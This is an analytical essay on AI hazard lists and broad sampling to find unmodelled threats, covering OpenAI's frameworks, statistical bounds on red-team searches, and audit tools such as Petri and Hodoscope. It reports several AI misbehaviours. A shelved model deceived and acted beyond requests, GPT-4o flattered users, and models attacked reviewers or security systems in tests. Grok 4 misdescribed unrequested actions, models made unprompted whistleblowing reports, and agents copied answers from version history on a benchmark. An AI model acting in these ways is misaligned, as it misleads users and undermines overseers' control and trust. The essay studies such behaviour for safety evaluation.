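Cybersecurity had been on OpenAI's list for more than two and a half years when the company warned about Astra. The warning signs had built up gradually. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

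That December, OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach its High level. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High. On August 6, after a few days of testing, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. A similar sequence had occurred in the biology domain a year earlier. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI warned about biological weapons in June 2025 and released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High, in July.

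This is a success for targeted testing. OpenAI had about eight months between its general warning about High cyber ability and its finding on Astra, and it used part of the following month to improve its protections. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also delayed parts of Astra's development and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

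OpenAI would probably have noticed Astra's hacking ability without a list, because it sells coding tools and closely measures its models' programming skill. The list mattered mainly because OpenAI had set the consequence in advance, so its own framework required it to act while it had a product to launch.

The success also depended on a revision. In 2023, a model could reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". In April 2025, OpenAI changed this to many well-defended critical systems. Expert tests on a browser and an operating system can support a finding under the newer wording, but could hardly have shown that a model can break all software. The other route to the Critical level, carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal, stayed the same, so without the revision OpenAI would have had to rely on that route or wait for much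 broader evidence. A domain can therefore be listed for years with a threshold too high to give a useful warning.

### Software flaws and the lowest cyber level

OpenAI's 2023 framework had four risk levels in each category, from Low to Critical. In cybersecurity, a model was rated Low if it gave attackers little help with programming and couldn't carry out parts of an attack. OpenAI deliberately left the discovery of vulnerabilities out of this assessment, arguing that the harm comes mainly from building and using exploits, and much less from finding individual flaws. At the higher levels, discovery counted only when the model could also turn a flaw into a working exploit.

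Three years later, AI has made security flaws much easier to find. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

The steady share of recorded flaws known to be used in attacks partly supports OpenAI's old reasoning. If finding flaws were the main obstacle for attackers, that share might have risen as AI made flaws easier to find. Instead, about 98.6% of recorded flaws still have no known use in an attack. Many people who look for flaws are defenders who want to fix them, and an attacker still has to build an exploit, reach a target and avoid detection.

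But a steady share of a larger total means more exploited flaws. At 1.4%, an increase from 50,000 to 100,000 recorded flaws would raise the number that attackers use from 700 to 1,400. Defenders also have to check and repair the others, because they can't know in advance which ones attackers will choose. When an attacker finds a flaw and keeps it secret, it doesn't enter the public record until someone else discovers it, so the records are a poor measure of how many flaws attackers are finding for themselves with AI.

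OpenAI's list had the right domain in this case, but its lowest level left out an ability that turned out to matter. The 2025 version still pairs discovery with exploitation, since one condition for its High level is that a model automates both for flaws that are useful in real operations. A model that only finds flaws, but finds many of them quickly, could fall short of that condition and still change the workload of software maintainers.

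### GPT-4o and emotional reliance

On April 25, 2025, ten days after OpenAI removed persuasion from its list, the company updated GPT-4o, a model many people used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

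OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had picked up a sign of the problem just by talking to the model, whose behaviour felt slightly off to them. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to favourable results from tests that measured other things and released the model.

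OpenAI's old persuasion category would probably not have prevented the problem with GPT-4o. It compared the persuasiveness of a model's writing with that of human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece. A model can score modestly on such a test and still tell millions of users that their bad ideas are good. The problem was how GPT-4o tended to behave in ordinary conversations, which a test of its best performance would not show.

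Later findings suggested a wider problem of emotional reliance. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models, but it did not make it a Tracked Category.

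This problem arguably fell outside what the severe-harm list was meant to catch. OpenAI set a high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and it left many lesser harms, along with its work on emotional well-being, to other teams and policies. It also requires a tracked harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, but a company can withdraw a bad update within days.

The line between lesser and severe harm is less clear for a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm includes grave injury to thousands of people. If one in 500 of the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's estimate came to grave harm, the total would be 2,400. That rate is invented, and the estimate measures attachment, not injury, but a rare effect could reach the threshold in this way without any single dramatic event. Reliance built up over months may also be harder to reverse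 than a software update.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the alignment tests

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company's head of safety systems said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). That makes its failure to check back more serious, because people watch such a model less closely.

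Alignment tests examine what a model tends to do, whereas capability tests examine what it can do. In one of OpenAI's alignment tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, an automated reviewer has just blocked an action the model attempted. The model passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command or tries to get around the reviewer. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

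After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, a harm that came before any release, OpenAI designed another alignment test, which gives a model extremely hard or impossible tasks and tempts it to attack the surrounding security systems instead. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra did not try at all. On September 1, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later, it shelved the next version because of how that version behaved, which suggests that each new model needs its own testing even when the previous one did well.

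OpenAI has listed deception under several categories. In 2023, it included tests for deception in the persuasion category. When it dropped persuasion in 2025, it named deception as an example of "undermining safeguards", one of its lower-tier Research Categories. Its May 2026 list covers deception under loss of control, where most of the levels are still exploratory. OpenAI therefore knew about the hazard throughout, and it stopped the release even though the Preparedness Framework has no High or Critical threshold for deception.

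OpenAI is now making this kind of decision more formal. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said a framework was in preparation. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* included alignment testing among the steps for using a model internally.

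The GPT-6.1 case is good evidence for testing beyond the top tier of a list. It is weaker evidence for broad sampling, because OpenAI already had reason to worry about deception and unauthorised actions and had built tests for both.

### Why the cases don't give a miss rate

Counting catches and misses across these cases would not show how well the lists work, because people notice a miss only when it has visible effects that they can trace to a model. Millions of people could see GPT-4o's flattery. A model that slightly worsened decisions in thousands of offices might do more damage without anyone noticing that the bad decisions were connected.

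Suppose the lists have missed 20 problems, ten conspicuous and ten quiet. If people notice half of the conspicuous ones and one in 20 of the quiet ones, they will find, on average, five conspicuous problems and half a quiet one. About 91% of the known misses will be conspicuous, although only half of all the misses are. A company that used its known misses to decide what to add to its list would keep preparing for conspicuous problems.

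The problems that companies are known to have caught are also a selected group. OpenAI itself announced its concerns about Astra's cyber ability, but it confirmed the decision on GPT-6.1 only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Companies may have found and fixed other problems, in named domains or outside them, without telling anyone.

OpenAI excluded lesser harms on purpose, so a fair test of its list would look for severe harms that came from outside it. None of the four cases meets that description, but such harms would be rare even if the list had a serious gap. If unlisted threats caused a severe harm once every ten years on average, at random times, the chance of seeing none in the three years since OpenAI's first list would still be *e*^(−3/10), or about 74%.

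## How broad sampling can find a threat nobody has modelled

Severe harms are too rare to show quickly whether a list of hazards has a serious gap, and monitors want to find any gap before such a harm occurs. They can use broad sampling to look for dangerous abilities directly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use.

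The monitor first builds a sampling frame, which is a list of tasks or a method of generating them. The monitor then gives the model tasks drawn from the frame, picks out any result that looks alarming, and follows it up.

Suppose the monitor samples from a list of tasks from ordinary jobs and draws one for a logistics planner. A supermarket chain has lost a warehouse to a fire, and the planner must reroute deliveries so that no shop runs out of food. A new model does this far better than any earlier one. Nobody has listed supply planning as a hazard, but a reviewer notices that the same skill could be used to cause shortages. A model that can keep the shops stocked with one warehouse gone may be able to work out which three warehouses an attacker should disable to empty the shops. The monitor tests this on an invented network, and the model succeeds. If real attackers lack the skill, the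 monitor now has the beginnings of a threat model.

The task's writer didn't need to foresee the threat, but the sampling frame had to include logistics, and someone had to recognise that a good delivery plan could be dangerous.

### What each sampling frame leaves out

A monitor can use as its sampling frame a list compiled for another purpose, such as a catalogue of scientific fields or O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. The people who compiled such a list weren't thinking about AI hazards, so it isn't skewed towards the concerns of biosecurity or cyber specialists. The monitor can also number the entries and sample them with known probabilities.

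An occupational list leaves out whatever people don't do for a living, including most crime and work no person could do, such as reading every planning application in a country overnight. It also lists tasks one at a time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that several moderate abilities can be effective when a suitable workflow combines them. A list of 1,000 tasks contains 499,500 possible pairs, far too many to test, so testing can miss a danger that needs two skills together even if both are on the list. A catalogue of scientific fields has a similar gap when a danger depends on combining two fields or on practical skills nobody has written down.

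Another way is to have a model write the tasks. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a system in which one model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist receives a random selection from an archive of earlier tasks and proposes a new family of tasks, written as a program that includes the scoring. If the proposal is too similar to the closest matches in the archive, the scientist discards it. Otherwise the subject attempts the tasks several times, and the system records a capability if it consistently succeeds or a failure mode if it consistently fails. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed the filter, at about ten cents each.

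About 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new at the end, but repeated runs from different random starting points produced much the same collection. Lu and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the method gives a stable picture of a model's abilities. It could also mean that the scientist never proposes some tasks, however many times it runs.

Sampling a model repeatedly may produce little variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Adding a second model gives only limited extra variety, because the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to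 0.82. When the request was for a metaphor about time, the largest group of answers compared it to a river.

Designers try to counter this repetition. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) shows the task-writing model its earlier proposals and asks it for tasks that could reveal surprising capabilities or failures. But what counts as surprising still depends on that model. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that crowds of people produce variety naturally because the participants differ.

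In open-ended testing, people probe a model for unexpected behaviour or ability without a fixed test set. This can find threats nobody has modelled, because testers can follow a hint, change direction and try something nobody wrote down. But they leave out what they find tedious, what they lack the skill to judge and what takes longer than the time they have. An afternoon with a model won't reveal what it can do in a week-long project. Testers also don't sample tasks with known probabilities, so when they find nothing, nobody can calculate what that rules out.

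Ordinary users explore a model on a much larger scale, and a developer can turn their conversations into a frame. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that people had with an earlier OpenAI model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company has started using the method before releases. The frame includes odd requests that no tester would invent, but they were all made to the old model, so few will be for things that only the new one can do. For their main study, Williams and colleagues also excluded business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, which may well contain some serious misuse.

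Each sampling frame has gaps that another can partly fill. Job lists omit crime, but people exploring freely can try criminal tasks. Those people tend to avoid tedious tasks, which a model can write in large numbers. Using two frames is therefore better than drawing twice as many tasks from one, although no frame will contain a task that is unlike anything in recorded work or model training data and that people wouldn't think to try.

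The monitor must also decide how to draw tasks from the frame. A guided search, which uses each result to choose the next task, usually finds more failures than random draws do. In *ProEval* (2026), guided methods found significantly more failures in mathematics than random generation did. Random draws, however, let the monitor estimate how many failures remain. A monitor who wants both benefits should keep the two sets of results separate.

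### Recognising a danger that nobody has defined

In targeted testing, the threat model determines which results are bad. A broad sample has no such guide and may produce thousands of results, nearly all of them harmless, while the dangerous one may look like competent office work. Williams and colleagues say that realistic traffic reduces the problem of coverage to two smaller ones, getting enough conversations and auditing them sensitively enough to notice what is wrong. The audit is harder to buy than the conversations because it must recognise a danger nobody has described.

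Without a definition of the threat, monitors have to rely on substitutes, such as a jump in score over the previous model. If the old model solved 20% of the logistics tasks and the new one solves 60%, somebody should look. The jump may be a false alarm if the tasks leaked into the training data or testers gave the new model more computing power. This check can also miss gradual change. If the alarm goes off at a rise of 15 points, a model family that gains 5 points with each release can go from 20% to 70% in ten releases without triggering it. Comparing each model with a fixed old one as well as with its predecessor would catch that.

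**A departure from what general ability predicts** is a subtler signal. The monitor plots earlier models' scores on logistics tasks against their scores on general reasoning and fits a line. If the line predicts 40% for the new model and it scores 70%, something specific to logistics has improved. If a monitor checks 200 kinds of task and investigates any score more than two standard deviations above the line, about 2.3% will qualify by chance, or four or five false alarms per model. The signal also misses any danger that develops in step with general ability. If a model becomes able to plan an attack on the food supply just when its general ability predicts it will, its score will fall on the line and the monitor won't investigate.

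Specialists can notice things that scores don't show, so **expert surprise** is worth recording. But their surprise depends on what they expected. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how experts repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Leading mathematicians described the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark as their best guesses at what would stump AI. Within months of its release in November 2024, an OpenAI model raised the best score from 2% to 25%. Every new model will surprise experts who expect too little, so their surprise is useless as an alarm. After a few years they may stop being surprised, and then they will miss things. Experts may also have the wrong expertise. For example, a logistics specialist may admire the delivery plan without thinking about how an attacker would use it.

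These signals all measure how unexpected a result is, and an unexpected result can be harmless. Only **a generic severity question** addresses harm directly. A reviewer might ask of every result, "If anyone could do this cheaply, could thousands of people die?" To answer, the reviewer has to improvise a threat model in a few minutes. The answer therefore depends on the reviewer's imagination and alertness, and a reviewer can see a route to disaster in a chemistry lesson or, when tired, miss the danger in the delivery plan.

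Monitors have few good severity scales to borrow. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish between levels of harm. Of those, 14 give a principled reason for their levels. The other 22 rely on their authors' judgement or a model's labels, or give no reason.

A model can apply the severity question to thousands of results overnight, but its mistakes may be hard to see. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the automated judge mostly agreed with people about whether an answer was correct, but less so on very difficult tasks, where new abilities appear. It was also slightly too generous. A second model is not a fully independent check. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that models from different companies choose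 the same wrong answers more often than their separate error rates would predict.

The monitor should assess every result for severity of harm and use the other signals to decide which results people read first. If it assessed only unexpected results, it would miss every danger that had been expected.

### Following up

Most of the results that even a good reviewer flags will be harmless, because real hazards are rare. Suppose 1,000 results include five real hazards, and the reviewer flags four of them along with 5% of the 995 harmless results, or about 50. Only four of the 54 flagged results, about one in 14, are real hazards.

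Follow-up therefore has to start with quick checks: repeating the test, reading the transcript and looking for a leaked answer or a faulty score. If the result holds up, specialists use better tools and more computing power to see how far the ability goes, and ask who could use it and what stops them now. A week of specialist work on each of the 54 results would take one team more than a year. If the quick checks leave eight, the team needs two months.

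### What a run of random draws can establish

The basic sum concerns luck. Let *p* be the share of tasks in the frame that would reveal a hazard. Each random draw misses with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent draws all miss with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1%, the monitor needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

The same calculation also works in reverse when a search finds nothing. If no hazard appears in *n* draws, we can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*, because a higher *p* would give less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3.0/*n* for small *p*. So 300 draws without a hazard put *p* below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%, with the same confidence.

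Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to tests for harmful output and calculates how often a search finds nothing even though the hazard is there:

| Share of draws that would reveal the hazard | 250 draws | 520 draws | 2,100 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
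| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A few hundred draws are therefore good for finding hazards that are common in the sampling frame, but not rare ones. If a hazard turns up once in 10,000 draws on average, a monitor who makes 520 will miss it about 19 times in 20.

These figures assume that drawing the right task is enough to raise an alarm. But the test must also bring out the ability, and a reviewer must notice it. If each happens half the time, only a quarter of the relevant draws lead to an alarm. The monitor then needs 1,197 draws instead of 299, and 300 clean draws put the share below 4% instead of 1%. Improving the reviewers can help as much as quadrupling the sample.

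A search that keeps finding things raises a different question, which is how much variety remains. The Good-Turing estimate answers it by counting the kinds of finding that have appeared exactly once. Suppose the monitor has 200 findings, sorted into kinds, and 12 kinds have appeared once. The chance that the next finding is of a new kind is then about

12 ÷ 200 = 6%.

The reason is that 12 of the 200 findings, or 6%, are each the only one of their kind in the sample. Any of those 12 would have been new if it had come last.

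According to *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software testing, Alan Turing developed the estimators while breaking Enigma codes. Ecologists use them to estimate how many species they have yet to see. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if testers have found no errors, any error would be a new kind of result, so the estimated chance of seeing a new kind of result is an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes an error.

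The 6% is a rough estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on how far such an estimate can be from the truth when the draws are independent. With 95% probability, the error is at most about 36 percentage points for 200 findings and under 4 points for 20,000. The error is usually smaller than this worst case, but 200 findings are too few to guarantee a smaller one.

The estimate also depends on how the monitor sorts the findings. If someone groups the 12 rare kinds into three broader kinds with four findings each, no kind has appeared exactly once, and the estimate drops from 6% to zero even though the model hasn't changed.

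A bound designed for a single look becomes unreliable if the monitor checks the figure every day and stops when it looks good, because a lucky day will eventually come. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with an imaginary bet. Suppose the monitor wants to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session is below 10%. In a simple version of the bet, a gambler starts with $1, and the money grows by 5% after each session without a new kind of failure and shrinks by 45% after each session with one. If the true chance is exactly 10%, the bet is fair, since 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. If the chance is higher, the gambler loses on average. While the chance remains at 10% or more, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The monitor can therefore check after every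 session, and stop and conclude that the chance is below 10% if the money reaches $20.

Li and colleagues combine many such bets, with different stakes and starting points. They tried the method on almost 5,000 recorded sessions of AI agents writing software, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. When a cheap automated judge did most of the labelling, the number of sessions needing a careful label fell to 896, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943. A 10% limit may be good enough for ordinary software faults, but it is weak assurance against a hazard that could kill thousands, and certifying it takes a lot of data.

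### How the assumptions fail

**Draws may not be independent.** Test writers often produce families of similar tasks, and a model that fails one task in a family will tend to fail the others. Suppose 299 tasks come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. Kaur's correction divides the count by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, which leaves about 157 effective draws. The chance of hitting a hazard with a 1% share falls from 95% to about 79%. Adaptive probing reduces the effective count further. An expert who asks 100 questions, each based on the last answer, has run one trial, because all the questions follow the same line of attack.

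A bound from 3,000 clean draws applies only to the model that the monitor tested. Its successor may have gained a dangerous ability in training. Li and colleagues' method can correct for some changes, such as a sample with too many coding tasks, but only if the monitor knows how the sample differs from real use, which nobody knows for uses that don't exist yet.

An attacker doesn't choose tasks at random. If one task in 10,000 reveals a hazard, ordinary users may rarely come across it, but an attacker who finds it can return to it every day. The share *p* therefore measures how hard a hazard is to find by chance, not how likely someone is to use it.

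The frame may omit a hazard that is common outside it. Kaur shows that a clean result places no limit on harm in real use unless something links the test tasks to real ones. The share *p* also depends on how the monitor drew up the frame. Doubling the frame's length with harmless cookery tasks halves *p* without making the model safer.

Drawing more samples doesn't solve any of these problems or show how bad an unseen hazard would be. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an event too rare for any sample to detect could still do enormous damage. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

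### The case for breadth

The argument for broad sampling starts from the claim that lists of hazards reflect what people have already imagined. Yu and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, 170 test known risks with predetermined triggers, 33 look for new forms of risks that people partly understand, and only two look for risks that nobody anticipated. The best objection is that sampling frames also come from the past, since job lists describe existing jobs and models learn from existing text. But a frame requires less foresight than a list of hazards. Someone compiling one has to think of rerouting deliveries, but doesn't have to foresee that this could starve a city. The claim therefore still supports broad sampling, but only within what the frame covers.

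The next premise is that AI abilities improve unevenly, so a model may become dangerous in a domain where nobody is looking. Gekker and colleagues recommend wide coverage in tests within a single field for a related reason, to protect against surprising differences in progress. A sceptic can answer that the famous surprises have mostly been about timing. FrontierMath measured mathematics because people already expected AI to improve at it, and they were wrong only about how soon. More frequent targeted tests would deal with such surprises. Uneven progress is therefore a strong reason to distrust old results, but it shows only that an unlisted danger is possible, not that one is likely.

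Defenders of broad sampling also say it can estimate what the list of named domains misses. Google's acceptance rule lacks evidence about harm from unlisted paths, and a random sample of tasks outside those domains would at least provide some.

Shallow elicitation is the most serious problem for this premise. A broad programme can put only a little effort into each task, and AISI's cyber results show how much ability testers can miss when they use little compute. Suppose, using Kaur's figures, that an expert campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide the same evidence, if one prompt in 1,000 draws harm from a dangerous model and one in 2,000 from an acceptable one. But testers can build such a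 campaign only when they know what they are looking for.

A monitor can measure part of this weakness. Kaur recommends running a procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability, to see how often the procedure finds it. A broad programme could do something similar by hiding tasks from the named domains in its sample without telling the reviewers. If they flag six of 20 known hazards, the programme catches about 30%, and the bound from a clean search should be 10/*n* instead of 3/*n*. The true figure for unlisted threats is probably lower, because reviewers already know about named hazards such as bioweapons. Targeted tests have limits too, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests in general can't rule out a given harmful capability. Still, a broad search that finds nothing shows only that hazards are not both common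 in the sampling frame and easy to see.

Finally, varied tests should be harder to prepare for. A developer can train a model on material like a fixed test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. But varying the subject doesn't disguise a test. Williams and colleagues gave a model records of six kinds of evaluation, from mathematics to scheming, and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. It identified between 98.9% and 100% of them as tests, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled as tests about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones built from real messages. Realism made the simulated conversations hard to recognise as tests, which drawing at random from a list of exam-style tasks would not do. Gekker and colleagues also note that changing the mix of tests can make results inconsistent, so that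 a monitor can't tell whether the model or the test has changed. Keeping some tasks fixed and drawing the rest afresh would reduce that problem.

A further, practical objection to broad sampling is that nobody may be able to act on what it finds. Gekker and colleagues recommend setting the decision and the threshold before getting results, and broad sampling reverses that order. Suppose a monitor reports that a new model is extremely good at planning deliveries. The company has no threshold for logistics, no safeguard to switch on and no reason to delay the release. Gekker and colleagues also warn that many low-quality tests usually reveal no more than a single good one.

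A surprising result should trigger an investigation, not a safeguard. The monitor can prepare for this without knowing what the surprise will be, by naming an investigator and giving them time and the power to ask for a delay. Without such an arrangement, the objection holds, as it did when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease.

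## What broad searches of AI models have found

Researchers have run broad searches on real AI models since early 2025. The earliest had one model invent tasks for another.

### One model inventing tasks for another

Lu and colleagues started their task-writing system with trivial examples, such as repeating the words "Hello, world!". The "scientist" model checked the code for each task it proposed, and made the tasks harder or easier depending on how well the "subject" model did. It also kept only the proposals it judged "interestingly new" compared with the closest earlier tasks.

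When GPT-4o filled both roles, the tasks that passed this filter fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, creative writing and legal texts. People recruited online judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers agreed well with the automatic scoring (F1 score of 0.86). F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the software passes answers that people reject or rejects answers that people pass.

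The surprises were small. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but got three arithmetic operations in a row wrong. Asked to reverse the words of a sentence and change "dog" to "cat", it reversed the words but didn't change "dog". One of the surprising successes is doubtful. The question describes a solid object from several sides and, read literally, gives its height as 7 units in the front view and 5 in the side view. GPT-4o described a pyramid that rises 3 units from its base and has a total height of 5. Someone needs to check such answers carefully before a monitor relies on a list of discovered abilities.

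With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, the search produced 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o in 5,000 rounds, compared with 1,330 when GPT-4o wrote its own. Many of Claude's tasks were also more abstract or mixed several subjects. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest using several scientists. The totals may exaggerate the gain, because the scientist also decides which tasks count as new and Claude may have been more lenient.

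All the tasks were text questions that the subject answered in one turn, so the search would have missed any danger that appears only when a model works for days with tools. Lu and colleagues recommend the method as an addition to existing safety tests, not a replacement.

Later work has extended the idea. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* uses similar task generation to build better models, developing the tasks and models together. *Differences That Matter* (2025) trains the auditor, the model that does the searching. A trained auditor and an untrained one each started from 20,000 pairs of images and questions and created new pairs to expose errors in PaliGemma 2, a small model that answers questions about images. The trained auditor succeeded far more often.

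*ProbeAgent* (2026) applies automated search to agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. It ran them in 347 generated environments, collected 1,244 failures that it could explain, and derived 536 descriptions of how agents fail. It compared its own groups with eight fixed categories on 961 of the failures. The fixed category for incomplete work held 264 failures, which *ProbeAgent* divided among 163 groups. A developer who saw only the fixed category would know that agents leave work unfinished, but not the many reasons why.

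Sorting failures this finely makes it hard to tell a pattern from a coincidence, because even the largest new group had only 11 failures. Some groups included failures from different models, or from one model running in different software, and those groups are more likely to be real patterns.

These searches are more useful to a developer trying to fix a product than to a monitor looking for hazards. *ProbeAgent* and *Differences That Matter* collect failures, but a dangerous ability would show up as a success on a task. Lu and colleagues recorded both successes and failures, but did not assess whether any of the successes could help someone do harm.

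### Looking through records of what agents did

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that searches records of agents' past work for actions that are common in one group of records and rare in another. Each group might come from a different model taking the same test. A model first summarises each action, leaving out project-specific details. The tool then places similar summaries close together on a map and highlights the areas where one group is over-represented. A person reads examples from those areas and decides whether anything is wrong, so nobody has to define misbehaviour in advance.

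Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on more than 63,000 actions from three coding tests. In one test, Commit0, a model has to rewrite code that has been removed from a software project. The map showed an unusual cluster of actions by the model MiniMax-M2.5, which had been copying the original code from the project's version history. The benchmark's maintainers hadn't known that the history was accessible. After they closed the loophole, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each.

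Agents had already cheated in the same way on another test, SWE-bench, so this was a new instance of a known problem. It is still a useful example of how an automated reviewer can miss such cheating. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from SWE-bench, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it the report explaining the trick.

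The tool cut the reading a person had to do by a factor of 6 to 23. On a test made of impossible tasks, a reviewer using the tool reached the first clear case of cheating after about 4 actions on average, compared with 91 when choosing actions at random. On Commit0, the first action the tool showed was a clear case, but a reviewer choosing at random would have needed only about 6. The Commit0 loophole, the one new discovery, was therefore also the easiest to find. It had gone unnoticed because people were looking at the scores and not at what the models did.

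This method depends on differences between the models. If every model in the comparison cheated equally often and in the same way, no area of the map would stand out. Adding older or weaker models would help only if they behaved differently.

### Automated behavioural audits

Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has one model audit another's behaviour. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation or behaviour to explore. The auditor model makes up the details, such as a company, its emails and the tools the target model can use. It talks to the target over many turns and can go back and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcripts for qualities such as deception and flattery, and people read the worst ones.

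In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models. It examined whistleblowing most closely, in which a model reports its employer's wrongdoing without being told to. Models sometimes tried to report supposed wrongdoing that was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. They did so more when their instructions gave them more freedom to act and when the company's leaders were involved.

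Anthropic had already described whistleblowing when it released Claude 4, and researchers had written the harmless versions to find out what triggered it. From the audit, they learned something about the behaviour that they hadn't expected.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181, and tested newer models. Two auditors each ran the full set, producing 362 transcripts per model. The most interesting result was that xAI's Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them when questioned. Petri already scored unrequested action and deception separately, but researchers noticed how they occurred together by reading the transcripts. This is the closest the published audits come to a finding that nobody had specified in advance.

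### How far the seed instructions limit an audit

*ANCHOR* (2026), which presents a later audit tool for agents that work through the command line, describes Petri as testing "researcher-specified misalignment hypotheses". An audit with 181 seed instructions covers many behaviours, but somebody had to think of each starting point. The auditor's improvisation widens the search around those points but is unlikely to lead to a hazard unrelated to any of them.

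The mix of seed instructions also affects the scores. Suppose 20 of 200 instructions tempt a model to deceive, and it does so half the time, so it deceives in 5% of the transcripts. If the researchers replace 20 of the other instructions with similar temptations, the figure rises to 10%, although the model is the same. Anthropic calls this mix "largely arbitrary" and says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

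Researchers can measure how much an audit misses by planting something for it to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. They gave each version one of 14 troubling behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, then trained it not to admit to the behaviour. An investigator model examined every version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the behaviour at the end of each attempt, and succeeded if at least one was right.

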